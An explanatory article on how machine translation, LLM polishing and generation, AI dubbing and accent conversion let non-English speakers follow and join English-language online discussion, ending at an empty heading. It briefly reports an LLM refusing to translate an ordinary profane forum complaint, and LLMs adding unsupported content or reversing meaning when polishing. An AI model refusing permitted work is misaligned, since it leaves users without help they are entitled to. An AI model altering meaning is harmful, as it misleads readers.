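# AI translation, dubbing and writing tools and the participation of non-English speakers in English-language online discussion

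## How does language keep people out of English-language discussion online?

Most of the world does not speak English, but translation, dubbing and writing tools let people follow English-language discussion, and speak up in it, without having mastered the language. Machine translation software, which researchers began working on in the 1940s, turns text in one language into text in another and now runs inside web browsers, social platforms and video sites. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text, can also translate, correct or write it on request, so anyone with a phone can paste in a clumsy English paragraph and get a fluent one back. AI dubbing replaces the speech in a recording with synthetic speech in another language.

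Following a discussion and contributing to it are separate abilities. Someone may read English material through a translator for years and never post, while another person may publish an essay in good English with a tool's help and then be unable to understand the comments on it. An exchange requires using both abilities repeatedly, and quickly enough to reply before the other people leave.

### English speakers and English pages

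Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages that publishes estimates of native and total speakers, puts English at about 1.49 billion speakers in 2026. Some 372 million of them grew up with it and the other 1.12 billion learned it later. The UN's agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world, use the internet this year, which implies a world population of about 8.3 billion. So roughly 18 percent of people speak English, and between 4 and 5 percent speak it natively. Even if every English speaker were online, they would make up less than a quarter of internet users. (Two billion people remain offline altogether, and no translation tool helps them.)

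The count of second-language English speakers is uncertain because there is no agreed threshold between people who speak English and people who only studied it at school. A loose enough criterion brings the total number of English speakers to two billion. But a loose criterion is wrong for online discussion, because arguing on a forum takes much more English than ordering a meal. The share of people who could do so comfortably is probably below 18 percent.

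Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ by more than a factor of two. The most quoted comes from W3Techs, a company that surveys the technologies websites use. In its *Usage of content languages broken down by web servers* (2026), English accounts for 49.5 percent of all websites whose language the company could identify on 10 September 2026, and Spanish is second at 6.0 percent. According to its *Technologies Overview*, W3Techs excludes empty and duplicate sites and counts all the subdomains of a host such as wordpress.com as one site. A host with a vast number of blogs in dozens of languages therefore counts the same as a small business's website.

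The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI) is a research group that has measured languages online since 1996. Its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) puts English at about 22 percent of pages on the million most visited sites and about 20 percent of pages on the whole web, just ahead of Chinese at 19 percent.

Most of the disagreement concerns sites with several language versions. In *Resource*, a paper from the observatory, Pimienta (2022) argued that many sites choose a language to suit the visitor and show English to a survey program, so W3Techs records only English. By his account, W3Techs would count a hotel site in English, Thai and German only as English, while the observatory's method counts it for all three. Pimienta also objected that stray English words on a page, such as a copyright line or a navigation button, can mislead the detection software.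 He further objected that W3Techs looked only at home pages, but according to W3Techs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company visits a few inner pages in most cases.

The objection about multilingual sites seems right, but the observatory's own numbers are rough. OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) reports the group's first direct run of a language-detection program over the million most visited sites. It explains the 22 percent figure as approximately 56 percent divided by three, the average number of language versions per site, but that division gives about 19. The group also warns that its list of popular sites leans heavily toward the West (Chinese has under 3 percent of the pages there), so the result should not be applied to the whole web. The 20 percent figure for the whole web comes from a model described in OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet*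 (2025). The group starts from the number of speakers online, assumes that content roughly follows them, and adjusts for things like internet traffic and software support, with a margin of error of plus or minus 20 percent. Because of that assumption, the model's estimates will tend to show content following speakers.

The 64 percent still quoted as English's share of websites is a peak from 2022. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 55.6 percent in January 2015, 63.6 percent in January 2022 and 49.4 percent in January 2026. The web itself is unlikely to have changed that much that quickly. English reaches 59.8 percent among the thousand most visited sites in W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026), but the biggest sites are also the most likely to offer many languages, so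 counting one language per site is most misleading for them.

These figures don't measure conversation, since a page of product specifications counts as much as a page of argument, and a forum with ten million posts counts as one website. They suggest that somewhere between a fifth and a half of the web is in English, while 18 percent of people speak it. If the low end is right, English pages are roughly in proportion to English speakers, and the problem is more specific than a shortage of things to read in other languages. A particular discussion, about a piece of software, a treaty or a disease, may be going on only in English.

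### Five steps

Bhojpuri is a language of northern India and Nepal with about 53 million speakers. A hypothetical speaker, Sunita, repairs solar water pumps in Bihar. She went to school in Hindi and knows some English, mostly the names of parts. She has worked out why a common pump controller cuts out in humid weather. Owners of the same controller have been complaining about the fault for months on an English-language forum.

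A Hindi speaker who wants to discuss a fault on an English-language forum first has to find the discussion. When she searches in Hindi, she gets pages in Hindi. Guessing at English search terms does not help much either, because the forum's members use a nickname for the fault that she has never seen.

Suppose a customer sends a Bhojpuri speaker a link to an English-language thread. Her browser may not offer Bhojpuri, or may translate into it badly, so she picks Hindi. She still has to follow posters who abbreviate, joke and quote one another, and whose posts often depend on remarks made pages earlier.

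Writing is harder for her, because a fault report has conditions and exceptions that she does not know enough English to express. For example, she might need to explain that the controller fails above a certain humidity, but only after a cold night and only in units with the older seal.

If a Hindi speaker posts in Hindi on an English-language forum, most members scroll past, and a moderator may delete the post if the forum has an English-only rule. If she posts in broken English, some readers will take her for a beginner or a spammer, and even a correct explanation from her will get less attention than a confident wrong one.

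Finally, someone has to reply to the poster, and she has to deal with the reply. If someone asks in English whether she measured the voltage before or after the cut-out, she has to go back to the reading step while the thread moves on.

Because the steps come one after another, the losses compound. If, for illustration, four out of five people in Sunita's position got past each step, about a third would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If reading became effortless for all of them, the figure would rise only to 41 percent. The forum's members have no way of noticing these losses, because someone who gives up at the first or second step leaves no trace in the thread.

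### Learning English, or finding someone who has

The oldest way around the language barrier is to learn English, and 1.12 billion people have done so to some degree. Learning it takes years, usually money, and often a school that teaches it well. Even those who succeed need extra time whenever they write in English, an effect that researchers have measured most carefully among scientists.

Before building a translation system for 200 languages, a team at Meta interviewed 44 speakers of languages with little translation data (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022, *No Language Left Behind*). Many of them saw English as a route to jobs and mobility, but also believed that promoting it pushed their own languages further to the edge of public life.

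People who don't speak English have relied on relatives, colleagues and journalists who do. One interviewee described how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, older people in places without trustworthy institutions depended on relatives and acquaintances who were better with technology to bring them translated health information from international organisations. This kind of help mainly brings information to people who don't speak English. A relative passes on what he thinks they need to know, but is less likely to translate their views into English for strangers, and less likely still to do it again when the strangers reply.

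Volunteers have translated many lasting texts, such as encyclopedia articles, software manuals and recorded talks. Wikipedia, which volunteers write and translate, exists in more than 300 languages. Forum threads are poorly suited to volunteer translation because a thread may end within a day and matters to few people outside it.

### Large languages and low-resource ones

A Japanese speaker shut out of the English-language pump forum can reasonably fall back on a Japanese one. Japanese has about 126 million speakers, nearly all of them native. OBDILCI estimates that it has 2.2 percent of web content but only 1.2 percent of the world's speakers (counting bilingual people once for each language), which is more content per speaker than English has. The Japanese speaker can still discuss pumps in her own language, but she and foreign pump users miss out on each other's knowledge.

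Translation systems are trained on text, so they tend to work better in languages that have more of it. Japanese is a high-resource language, and the tools handle it comparatively well. Bhojpuri is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or recorded speech to train models on. For their interviews, Costa-jussà and colleagues classed a language as low-resource if it had fewer than one million publicly available sentences with translations. The number of speakers is a poor guide to which languages are low-resource. In their 2022 list, Icelandic, with a few hundred thousand speakers, is high-resource, while Marathi, with 99 million, is low-resource. The shortage of content is clearest in African languages. Pimienta estimated in 2022 that the 138 he covered had 9 percent of the world's speakers and 3 percent of web content.

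People with the fewest discussions in their own language also tend to have the worst tools for joining discussions in other languages. One Bhojpuri speaker told Costa-jussà and colleagues that translating a sentence with a commercial system and then fixing the result took longer than translating it by hand. The systems have changed since then. That speaker could also translate without them, and most of the 44 interviewees were immigrants living in the United States or Europe, 17 worked in technology, and many spoke fluent English, so the interviews provide little direct evidence about people whom language keeps out completely.

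Many speakers of smaller languages reach English through a third language, the one used in school, government and newspapers. Hindi has 611 million speakers, of whom 264 million learned it as a second language. The proportion is even higher for Swahili, which has 4 million native speakers and 91 million others. In Latin America the intermediate language is usually Spanish. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous communities in the Americas. The form was available in English and Spanish, and all but one answered in Spanish. The sample is tiny and the form was not offered in any Indigenous language, so the result shows only which of two outside languages these people were more comfortable using.

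Writing habits also keep people out. Mager and colleagues note that speakers of Quechua and Wixarika, a language of western Mexico, write them mostly in private messages, though also in memes and on Facebook. Someone may speak a language all day and never have written a public argument in it. Limited translation coverage is another barrier. Our World in Data, drawing on Ethnologue, counts more than 7,000 living languages, while the translation system Costa-jussà and colleagues built, unusually broad for its time, handled 202.

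The practical option for Sunita is to translate from Bhojpuri to Hindi in her head, then use a machine to translate the Hindi into English. This depends on the Hindi she learned at school, so her mother, who did not learn it there, cannot do the same.

### Three uses of the tools

In reader-side translation, the author writes in their own language and the platform or browser translates for each reader. Sunita uses it to read the thread in Hindi, which immediately makes reading easier. It could also help other people read her posts, since she could write in Hindi and every member could see English. But she can't control whether they see the translation. If members have to press a button, they must first care what a stranger has written in a script they cannot read. Automatic translation removes that step, but the platform decides whether to switch it on.

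Author-side translation moves the work of translating to the writer. Sunita writes her report in Hindi, turns it into English with a tool and posts the English. This makes it easier for her to write and to be read, because nobody else has to translate the post. But she cannot judge the result, so she may not notice if the tool has turned "after a cold night" into "on cold nights". Polishing, in which AI corrects or restyles English the author has already written, eases the same two steps for people who know enough English to write a draft and check that the corrected version keeps their meaning. Neither helps Sunita read the reply. For that she needs reader-side translation again, and a real exchange usually means switching between author-side and reader-side translation.

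Generation means using AI to produce the content itself from a short instruction in any language. Sunita could type one line in Hindi asking for a forum post about this controller failing in humid weather, and an LLM would write four good paragraphs. This takes her almost no work, but it fills the post with details she did not supply, and her own details were the reason to post. Somebody who has never seen the pump could type the same line and get the same four paragraphs. Because the same LLM can also translate, a reader of the finished English often cannot tell whether its content came from a repairer in Bihar or from the model.

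## How do text tools turn a post in another language into English?

Whether it is translating, polishing or generating text, a model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text it already has. The three uses differ in what the person supplies at the start, and so in how much of the finished English is their own.

### One word at a time

Suppose Sunita types the Hindi sentence *thandi raat ke baad controller band ho jaata hai*, "after a cold night the controller shuts off". The software first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are split into several. If the list has few entries for a script, the software splits words in that script into single characters, which makes them harder to translate. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, describe a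 Meta system that covers 1,600 languages and uses a list of 256,000 tokens. They suspect that poor coverage of rare scripts is one reason the system translates a few languages badly despite plenty of training text.

Next, a part of the model called the encoder turns each token into a long list of numbers and adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding tokens. For example, *band* can mean closed, stopped or switched off. After encoding, its numbers reflect that the sentence is about a controller, not a shop.

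A second part, the decoder, then writes the English from left to right. At each step it gives every token on the list a probability, based on the whole Hindi sentence and the English written so far. If the English so far is "After a cold night the controller", it might give "shuts" 50 percent, "cuts" 20 percent and "closes" 2 percent. The software picks one token, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

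The probability of a complete translation is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source text, y is the translation, and y₁ to yₙ are its tokens (roughly, its words). The bar means "given". If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.6, then "shuts" 0.5, "off" 0.9 and the full stop 0.9, the translation "It shuts off." has a probability of about 0.24. Long translations get tiny probabilities even when they are good, because many other wordings are also acceptable. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each, for example, come to about 0.005.

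Translation software can't check every possible English sentence, so it uses shortcuts to choose one. It can take the most probable token at each step, or use beam search, which keeps a handful of promising partial translations and drops the weaker ones. It can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which gives more varied text but more mistakes. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026), the average error score of a small version of Meta's 202-language model nearly doubled when it was switched from beam search to random drawing.

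### Dedicated models and LLMs

Dedicated translation models usually have the encoder and decoder described above, but most LLMs have no separate encoder. The instruction and the source text form one sequence, and the model continues it with the translation. The formula still holds, but x now covers everything before the translation. It can include the rest of the forum thread, a glossary of pump parts or a request to keep the tone casual.

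Most of LLMs' advantage over dedicated translation models comes from using the text around a sentence. Dedicated models typically learn from single sentences, so they ignore the rest of the document, according to a review of earlier work in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). They also tend to use the level of formality most common in their training data and to translate idioms word for word. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) states that machine translation has now almost fully moved to LLMs.

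LLMs still need training to get tone right. Kocmi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found that early versions of their model struggled with formality and idioms. They added training data consisting of social text in eight languages, labelled as formal or informal, and 50,000 sentences built around English idioms. The field's annual translation contest now includes slang too. Its task description for EMNLP (2026), a language-processing conference, includes tests of whether a system can carry over stretched spellings like "yuhuuuuuu" and abbreviations like "tbh" when asked.

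The two types are getting harder to tell apart, because many translation models are now LLMs with extra training. That training can make up for a model's smaller size. Alastruey and colleagues report that their specialised models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), match or beat a general LLM with 70 billion.

LLMs also paraphrase more freely. Marmonier and colleagues compared six LLMs, two dedicated models and human translators on English texts going into 54 languages. The humans were the least literal, but recent LLMs had closed much of the gap. When the researchers asked LLMs to revise their own translations, each version moved further from the wording of the original. They did not test translation into English, but it is reasonable to guess that the same holds there. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) found stiff, word-for-word phrasing in over 40 percent of translations by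 GPT-4, now an old model, and attributed it to training that rewards matching the source too closely.

Translating a forum post well takes some freedom, because a joke translated literally is usually no longer funny. But a model that is free to rephrase can also add things. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) examines such additions at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. Older models often failed by repeating one word over and over, which was easy to spot, while LLMs tend to add a few fluent words that fit the context. In one case, the source mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributed the program to North Korea. This is a small translation hallucination, meaning fluent content with no basis in the original. Human translators also add words, for example to spell out an acronym,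 so software that flags every addition would flag many good translations.

Translation models add or omit content often enough that developers track these errors. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, found them in 21 percent of the team's previous model's outputs on 5,000 real-world samples, and describes a 74 percent reduction in the new model. LLMs can also refuse to translate. Vasileva and Sim quote one that apologised for not translating a fairly ordinary kind of forum post, a complaint full of swearing about a file that would not open.

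### Languages with little text

Models learn to translate mainly from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages, and for many languages hardly any pairs exist. Alastruey and colleagues class a language as extremely low-resource if it has fewer than 40,000 pairs, roughly the Bible plus one other source. For many of the 1,600 languages they cover, the Bible is the only translated text available. It is a poor guide to how people write about everyday subjects, and the team warns that a model trained to write like it will sound very unnatural.

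The first remedy is to train one model on many languages together. Bhojpuri shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Hindi, so what a model learns from Hindi carries over to some extent. Alastruey and colleagues found that some languages with fewer than 1,000 sentence pairs still translate well, and think this is because they are similar to larger languages. Companies also like the approach for practical reasons. DeepL, a German translation company, used to build a separate model for each pair of languages. In *How we launched over 70 new languages on DeepL*, Grollmann, Buß and Ip describe how a single model for many languages let the company add more than 70 at once.

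Back-translation creates the missing pairs artificially. To teach a model to translate Bhojpuri into English, developers take ordinary English text and have an existing system translate it into Bhojpuri. They then train the new model to translate the machine-made Bhojpuri back into the original English. The Bhojpuri may be clumsy, but the model learns to produce English that people wrote. When Alastruey and colleagues added synthetic pairs to their training data, scores for translation into English from the least-resourced languages rose from about 38 to 41 on a 100-point scale. For those languages, the best results came when synthetic text made up 10 to 20 percent of the training data.

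Pivoting means translating through a third language. For example, a system can translate Bhojpuri into Hindi and then Hindi into English, which replaces one badly trained step with two well-trained ones. Pivoting also reduces the number of translation directions needed. Translating directly between every pair of 202 languages takes 202 × 201 = 40,602 directions, but using one of those languages as a pivot takes only 402. The drawback is that the second step uses only the output of the first. Nepali has separate words for yesterday (*hijo*) and tomorrow (*bholi*), while Hindi uses *kal* for both. If "yesterday's meeting" is translated from Nepali through Hindi, it can come out in English as "tomorrow's meeting", with no sign of the mistake in the Hindi text.

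Human translators also work through an intermediate language. Alastruey and colleagues commissioned translations of about 2,200 sentences into 109 low-resource languages and let translators work from one of eight languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Swahili.

Models can often translate from a language that they cannot translate into. The Meta system gives usable output, by a fairly loose standard, from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. Speakers of small languages may therefore find it easier to have their posts read in English than to read the replies in their own language.

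### What the systems of 2026 cover

Google Translate has the widest reach. It supports almost 250 languages, and more than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month, according to Yao (2026) in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. The service began in 2006 with statistics on how often words and phrases occur, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Google's Gemini models. DeepL covers more than 100 languages, and Tencent's Hy-MT3 covers 102, up from 38 in the previous version. Cohere's model covers 50, including Hindi but not Bhojpuri. TranslateGemma, a Google model for 55 languages, can run on a user's own phone or laptop, according to CIOL's *Google Unveils TranslateGemma*.

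General-purpose LLMs also translate, often better than dedicated translation tools. In Tencent's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored above the commercial translation services compared, including Microsoft's. Meta lists 1,600 languages, the most for any system here, but listing a language means only that the software will accept it.

### A post with no subject

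Someone in Japan posts やっと認めた (*yatto mitometa*, literally "finally admitted") under a news story about a faulty heater. The post leaves out who admitted something and what they admitted.

Japanese speakers leave out subjects and objects all the time when the context makes them clear. Chinese and Korean speakers do it as well, and linguists call the gaps zero pronouns, as *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) explains. A Japanese reader who has just read the story fills the gap without noticing it. A translator working into English has to choose:

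- "They finally admitted it." The company has owned up.
- "He finally admitted it." One man has, perhaps the company's president.
- "She finally admitted it." The same, if the president is a woman.
- "I finally admitted it." The writer is confessing to something.

The verb can also mean "approved", so "They finally approved it" is possible too, and would make sense under a story about a regulator.

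Suppose the model gives "They" a probability of 45 percent, "He" 30 percent, "I" 15 percent and everything else 10 percent. The software picks "They" and writes the rest of the sentence to fit. "They" is more likely to be wrong than right, according to these probabilities, but the software discards them once it has chosen. The reader sees the same English sentence they would see if "They" had scored 99 percent.

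Showing the software's probabilities would not help much, because a low one may only mean that there are several good ways to say the same thing, such as "shuts off" and "cuts out". To produce a useful warning, the software would have to work out which alternatives change the meaning. Leaving the subject out of the translation does not help either, since English readers who see "Finally admitted it" will usually assume the writer means "I".

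Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* uses a similar example, "Finally did it", to complain that automatic translation on X doesn't show readers where the software had to guess. According to Lin and Lensenmayer's *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), wrong guesses in translation from Japanese typically produce pronouns of the wrong gender and sentences that swap who did what to whom. The guesses may also be biased toward masculine forms. *ConGA* (2026), which tested translation from English into a language that marks gender more heavily, found that models mostly chose these forms when the source left the gender open.

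More context helps when it contains the missing information. *Efficiently Exploring Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation with In-context Learning* (2024) describes a Chinese sentence with no subject, about someone's research on media data. Without context, an LLM began its translation with "Our research". Given relevant passages from elsewhere, it correctly used "His". In the heater example, a system that translates each post separately lacks the information it needs, while one that also reads the news story probably gets it right. If the clue is in a photo or in last week's argument, it may still fail. Google Translate has buttons that let users add context and ask for alternatives, but a reader has to suspect a problem before using them.

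### One fault report, three ways

Sunita's brother Ravi knows more English than she does, and offers to write up the pump fault for the forum. His draft (invented, like the versions below) reads:

> hello all. this controller is cutting only when air is very wet and night before was cold. not all pieces, only with old seal. i open 6 and in 5 water was there behind seal. maybe i am wrong but first see the seal, dont change board!!

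It contains seven useful details: the humid air, the cold night, the old seal, the six controllers he opened, the water in five of them, his uncertainty, and the advice to check the seal before replacing the board.

If Sunita writes the same report in Hindi and a tool translates it, a good result would be:

> Hello everyone. This controller only cuts out when the air is very humid and the night before was cold. It doesn't happen with every unit, only those with the old seal. I opened six, and in five there was water behind the seal. I may be wrong, but check the seal first and don't replace the board.

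All seven details are hers, although almost none of the English words are.

Polishing starts from Ravi's English:

> Hello everyone. I've found that this controller cuts out in humid weather after a cold night, specifically in units with the older seal. Five of the six units I inspected had moisture behind the seal. I recommend inspecting the seal before replacing the board.

Six details survive, and "maybe i am wrong" has gone. A repairer's hunch now sounds like a finding.

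LLMs can also change the meaning of real texts when asked to polish them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to revise student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". An LLM told to fix only the grammar removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also added a condition about efficiency that the student had not mentioned. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an LLM asked to polish a scientific peer review added new information, though its instructions did not include preserving the content.

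How much a polishing tool changes a message depends heavily on the model. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four small open models to polish messages while keeping their meaning. The model that edited least changed 10 percent of the tokens, and the one that edited most changed 36 percent. The topic survived in nearly every case, but the model that edited most removed more than half of the signal that a trained classifier used to tell how hostile a message was. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21 percent of the tokens and kept most of that signal. So the loss comes less from rewording than from editing toward a particular idea of good writing.

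For generation, Ravi types only "write a forum post about this pump controller failing in humid weather":

> Has anyone else had this controller cut out in humid weather? I've been dealing with it for several weeks. Moisture can get into the enclosure and short the board. I'd suggest checking the cable entry points, adding silica gel and making sure the unit is well ventilated.

One of the seven details is his. The several weeks are made up, and the advice is generic and leaves out the seal. Generated text can introduce opinions as well as facts. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave some of them access to an LLM. Heavy LLM use was associated with an increase of nearly 70 percent in essays that took no side.

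Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned this difference into a number, using the same product formula as translation. They calculate how surprising the finished text is to a model that has not seen the person's input, −log P(y), and how surprising it is to a model that has, −log P(y | x). The person's share is the fraction of the surprise that their input removes:

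share = 1 − log P(y | x) / log P(y)

Suppose a post carries 300 bits of surprise on its own. If Ravi's draft reduces that to 30, his share is 90 percent. If his one-line request reduces it only to 250, his share is 17 percent. In two real ChatGPT requests, Xie and colleagues measured shares of 93 percent for an editing job and 16 percent for a piece of creative writing. People agreed with the ranking 96 percent of the time when shown pairs of texts whose scores were at least moderately far apart.

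The measure counts pieces of information but doesn't weight them by importance. If a polishing tool dropped the words limiting Ravi's report to old seals, his share would barely change, but owners of newer controllers would start taking them apart.

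## How do dubbing and speech tools let people be heard in English?

Sunita could film the repair instead of writing about it. She would open the controller, explain the fault in Hindi and point to the water behind the seal. AI dubbing would then replace her speech with English. Viewers who missed a detail in the dub could still see the water. Video also suits people who speak a language every day but rarely write it, provided the software supports that language.

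Like text tools, dubbing software has to translate. It also has to recognize the original speech correctly, match its timing and produce a voice that people are willing to listen to.

### From Hindi speech to English speech

In January 2020, Amazon researchers described a dubbing system made of separate programs that run in sequence. Commercial products still follow the same order, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining auto dubbing* (2026).

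Dubbing software first has to separate speech from other sounds. *PS-TTS* (2026) describes a system that splits the soundtrack into speech and background music and mixes the music back in at the end. A speech recogniser turns the speech into text, and another program works out when the speaker said each part. If two people talk, the system sorts the sentences by speaker so that each person can have a separate voice in the dub.

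Speech recognition makes more errors in some languages and accents than in others, and these errors carry through to every later step. If *nami* (moisture) is transcribed as *kami* (shortage), the translation will be a fluent English sentence about a shortage, and viewers will hear it in a confident voice.

The translation also has to fit the time available. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *X-Dubbing*, estimate how long a translation will take to say from its number of syllables and the average speaking rates of the two languages:

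expected duration = original duration × (new syllables ÷ new language's rate) ÷ (original syllables ÷ original language's rate)

Sunita's sentence *thandi raat ke baad controller band ho jaata hai* has 13 syllables. Suppose she says it in two seconds, and that Hindi speakers average seven syllables a second and English speakers six (round numbers for illustration). She is then speaking slightly slower than average, and an English voice matching her pace would say about 5.6 syllables a second. At that pace, "After a cold night the controller shuts off" has 11 syllables and should take 1.97 seconds, so it fits. "If the night before was cold, the controller switches itself off" has 16 and should take about 2.9 seconds, so the voice would have to speak 44 percent faster than that pace to finish on time.

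A translator under this pressure will favour short wordings, and the easiest way to shorten a sentence is to leave something out. Choi and colleagues therefore train their system to balance timing against meaning. It writes several candidate translations, speaks each one with a synthetic voice, and discards those with the wrong number of pauses. It scores the rest on speaking rate, on how well the sound matches the speaker's lips, and on translation quality, which it judges with quality estimation software that needs no human translation for comparison. One candidate counts as better than another only if it scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The researchers collected 7,752 such comparisons and trained the translator to prefer the better candidate in each.

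If Sunita stops talking to lift out the seal, the English should stop too, so that the speech matches the picture. Choi and colleagues' system detects where the original is silent and places pause markers at matching points in the translation. They trained and tested it on short clips of French talks translated into English, which are much easier to handle than a repair video from a noisy workshop.

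The last program in the chain is a speech synthesiser. The one in *X-Dubbing* gradually shapes random noise into speech, guided by the English text and a short recording of the original speaker. It copies the speaker's voice from the recording, which can be in another language. The amount of starting noise sets the length of the speech, so the software can match the length of the original clip exactly.

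### Moving the lips

English words rarely match the mouth movements of someone speaking Hindi. Choi and colleagues adjust the timing of the dubbed speech to fit the visible mouth movements, without changing the video. They object to redrawing the mouth instead because new lips can clash with the speaker's head movements and gestures, and because each language would then need its own copy of the video rather than just its own soundtrack.

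YouTube and Meta can alter a speaker's mouth movements to match dubbed audio. YouTube is testing this with selected channels, while Meta offers it as an option on Reels, the short videos on Facebook and Instagram. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram Reels adds more AI translations*, found that the result can look a little off. In *Expanding Translations to More Languages to Help You Reach Bigger Audiences*, Instagram advises creators to face the camera and keep their mouths uncovered. Sunita doesn't need lip-syncing if she films only her hands.

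### Live translation

A finished video can wait a few minutes for its dub, but a call has to be translated as people speak. One way to do this is to run the same chain of programs continuously on short pieces of speech. *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. Errors compound from one program to the next, and converting speech to text discards the speaker's voice and intonation. Intonation can carry meaning as well as feeling. In Hindi, *controller band ho gaya* means "the controller has shut off", and with a rising tone it becomes a question. If the recogniser leaves out the question mark, the translator receives the same text for both.

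Direct models turn speech in one language into speech in another without relying on a transcript. *Introducing Translatotron* (Google, 2019) presented what the company believed was the first such model, which could also keep the speaker's voice. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes a newer Google model with two parts. The first summarises the last ten seconds of incoming audio. The second predicts the translated audio a tenth of a second at a time, using small units of sound similar to a text model's tokens. It also predicts a little text to guide the audio.

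To train the direct model, Google ran recordings through a chain of speech recognition, machine translation and speech synthesis programs, lined up the original and translated words in time, and threw out examples where the translation came too late. The direct model avoids passing errors between programs during a call, but it may have picked up some of the chain's tendencies in training.

The main gain is speed. Misiunas and Ablavatski report a delay of four to five seconds for earlier chained systems and two seconds, plus some computing time, for their own model. *SimulU* (2026), a paper on live speech translation, cites earlier work that puts the longest delay listeners accept at around two seconds, depending on the conditions and languages.

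In a conversation, the delay occurs twice. If an English speaker asks Sunita a question, she hears the end of it two seconds late, and her answer takes another two seconds to reach him. Even if she replies at once, he waits four seconds, or eight to ten with the older systems. In a group call, someone else will often have started talking by then.

Shortening the delay makes the translation worse, because the model has to translate with less context. Hindi usually puts the verb at the end, so the model may have most of a sentence before it gets the word for what happened, and must either wait for the verb or guess it. heise online's *Google Real-Time Translator* (January 2026) adds a third demand, keeping the speaker's voice, which competes with speed and accuracy.

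Average delay can miss other timing problems in translated speech. *DIAL-S2ST* (2026) also measures how long the translation continues after the speaker has finished, which matters to anyone waiting to reply. *NaturalFlow* (2026) criticises the field for treating pauses as a by-product of the trade-off between quality and delay. A translation that arrives on time but keeps pausing mid-sentence can make a fluent speaker sound unsure.

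Google announced live translation between English and Spanish for its video-call service, Meet, in May 2025, according to Slator's *Google Reveals ‘Secret Sauce’ Behind Its AI Live Speech Translation*. By that November, the direct model could translate between English and Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese. Google reported promising results for Hindi, which was still in development. Its Pixel 10 phone also uses a chain to cover more languages. Speakers of languages outside the first five may therefore get slower, chained translation, or none.

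Viewers of a live-streamed lecture barely notice if the English runs five seconds behind, so the software can wait for more context and translate better. The delay becomes a nuisance only when viewers ask questions and the speaker answers them.

### Changing an accent

Ravi speaks some English, so he could narrate the video himself, but some viewers may struggle with his accent or take him less seriously because of it. Accent-changing software alters the pronunciation and keeps the words, so it is a spoken counterpart to polishing. It doesn't help Sunita, who doesn't speak enough English to use it.

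Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement*, built what they call the first accent conversion model that works on speech as it arrives. Training a model like this requires accented sentences paired with native-accented versions. Very few people can record the same sentence in both accents, so the researchers generated the native versions with a speech synthesiser. Their model makes the accent native-like while keeping the speaker's voice, rhythm and intonation, and they report that it performs about as well as the best models that cannot run live.

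The case for changing a speaker's accent rests largely on how listeners react to it. *PHONOS* (2026), which presents another real-time system, cites psychological research on why people disbelieve non-native speakers and on how accents affect trust. If viewers would discount Ravi's advice because of his vowels, changing the vowels gets the advice a fairer hearing. Another reason is privacy, since an accent can reveal where a speaker comes from, which might be dangerous for someone discussing politics. The US intelligence research agency that funded *PHONOS* also runs a programme on anonymous real-time speech.

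*It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of synthetic voice services, criticizes companies for marketing accent modification as a way to make speech more "professional". It warns that widespread use of such tools may add to inequality at work and to the gradual loss of regional accents. But the people interviewed for the study were more concerned about practical problems with speech technology than about accent bias, so users' priorities may differ from those of critics.

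*AURORA Model of Formant-to-Tongue Inversion for Didactic and Clinical Applications* (2026) describes an app that shows learners roughly where their tongue is as they speak. Its developers want only people who seek accent training to use it, and nobody to use it to pressure speakers into changing. This is a sensible condition, and applied to accent conversion, it would let Ravi switch the software on for his video but stop an employer from requiring it. Some harm to other people would remain, because the more speakers convert their accents, the less practice listeners get with unconverted ones, and the more those stand out.

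### Which languages YouTube dubs into English

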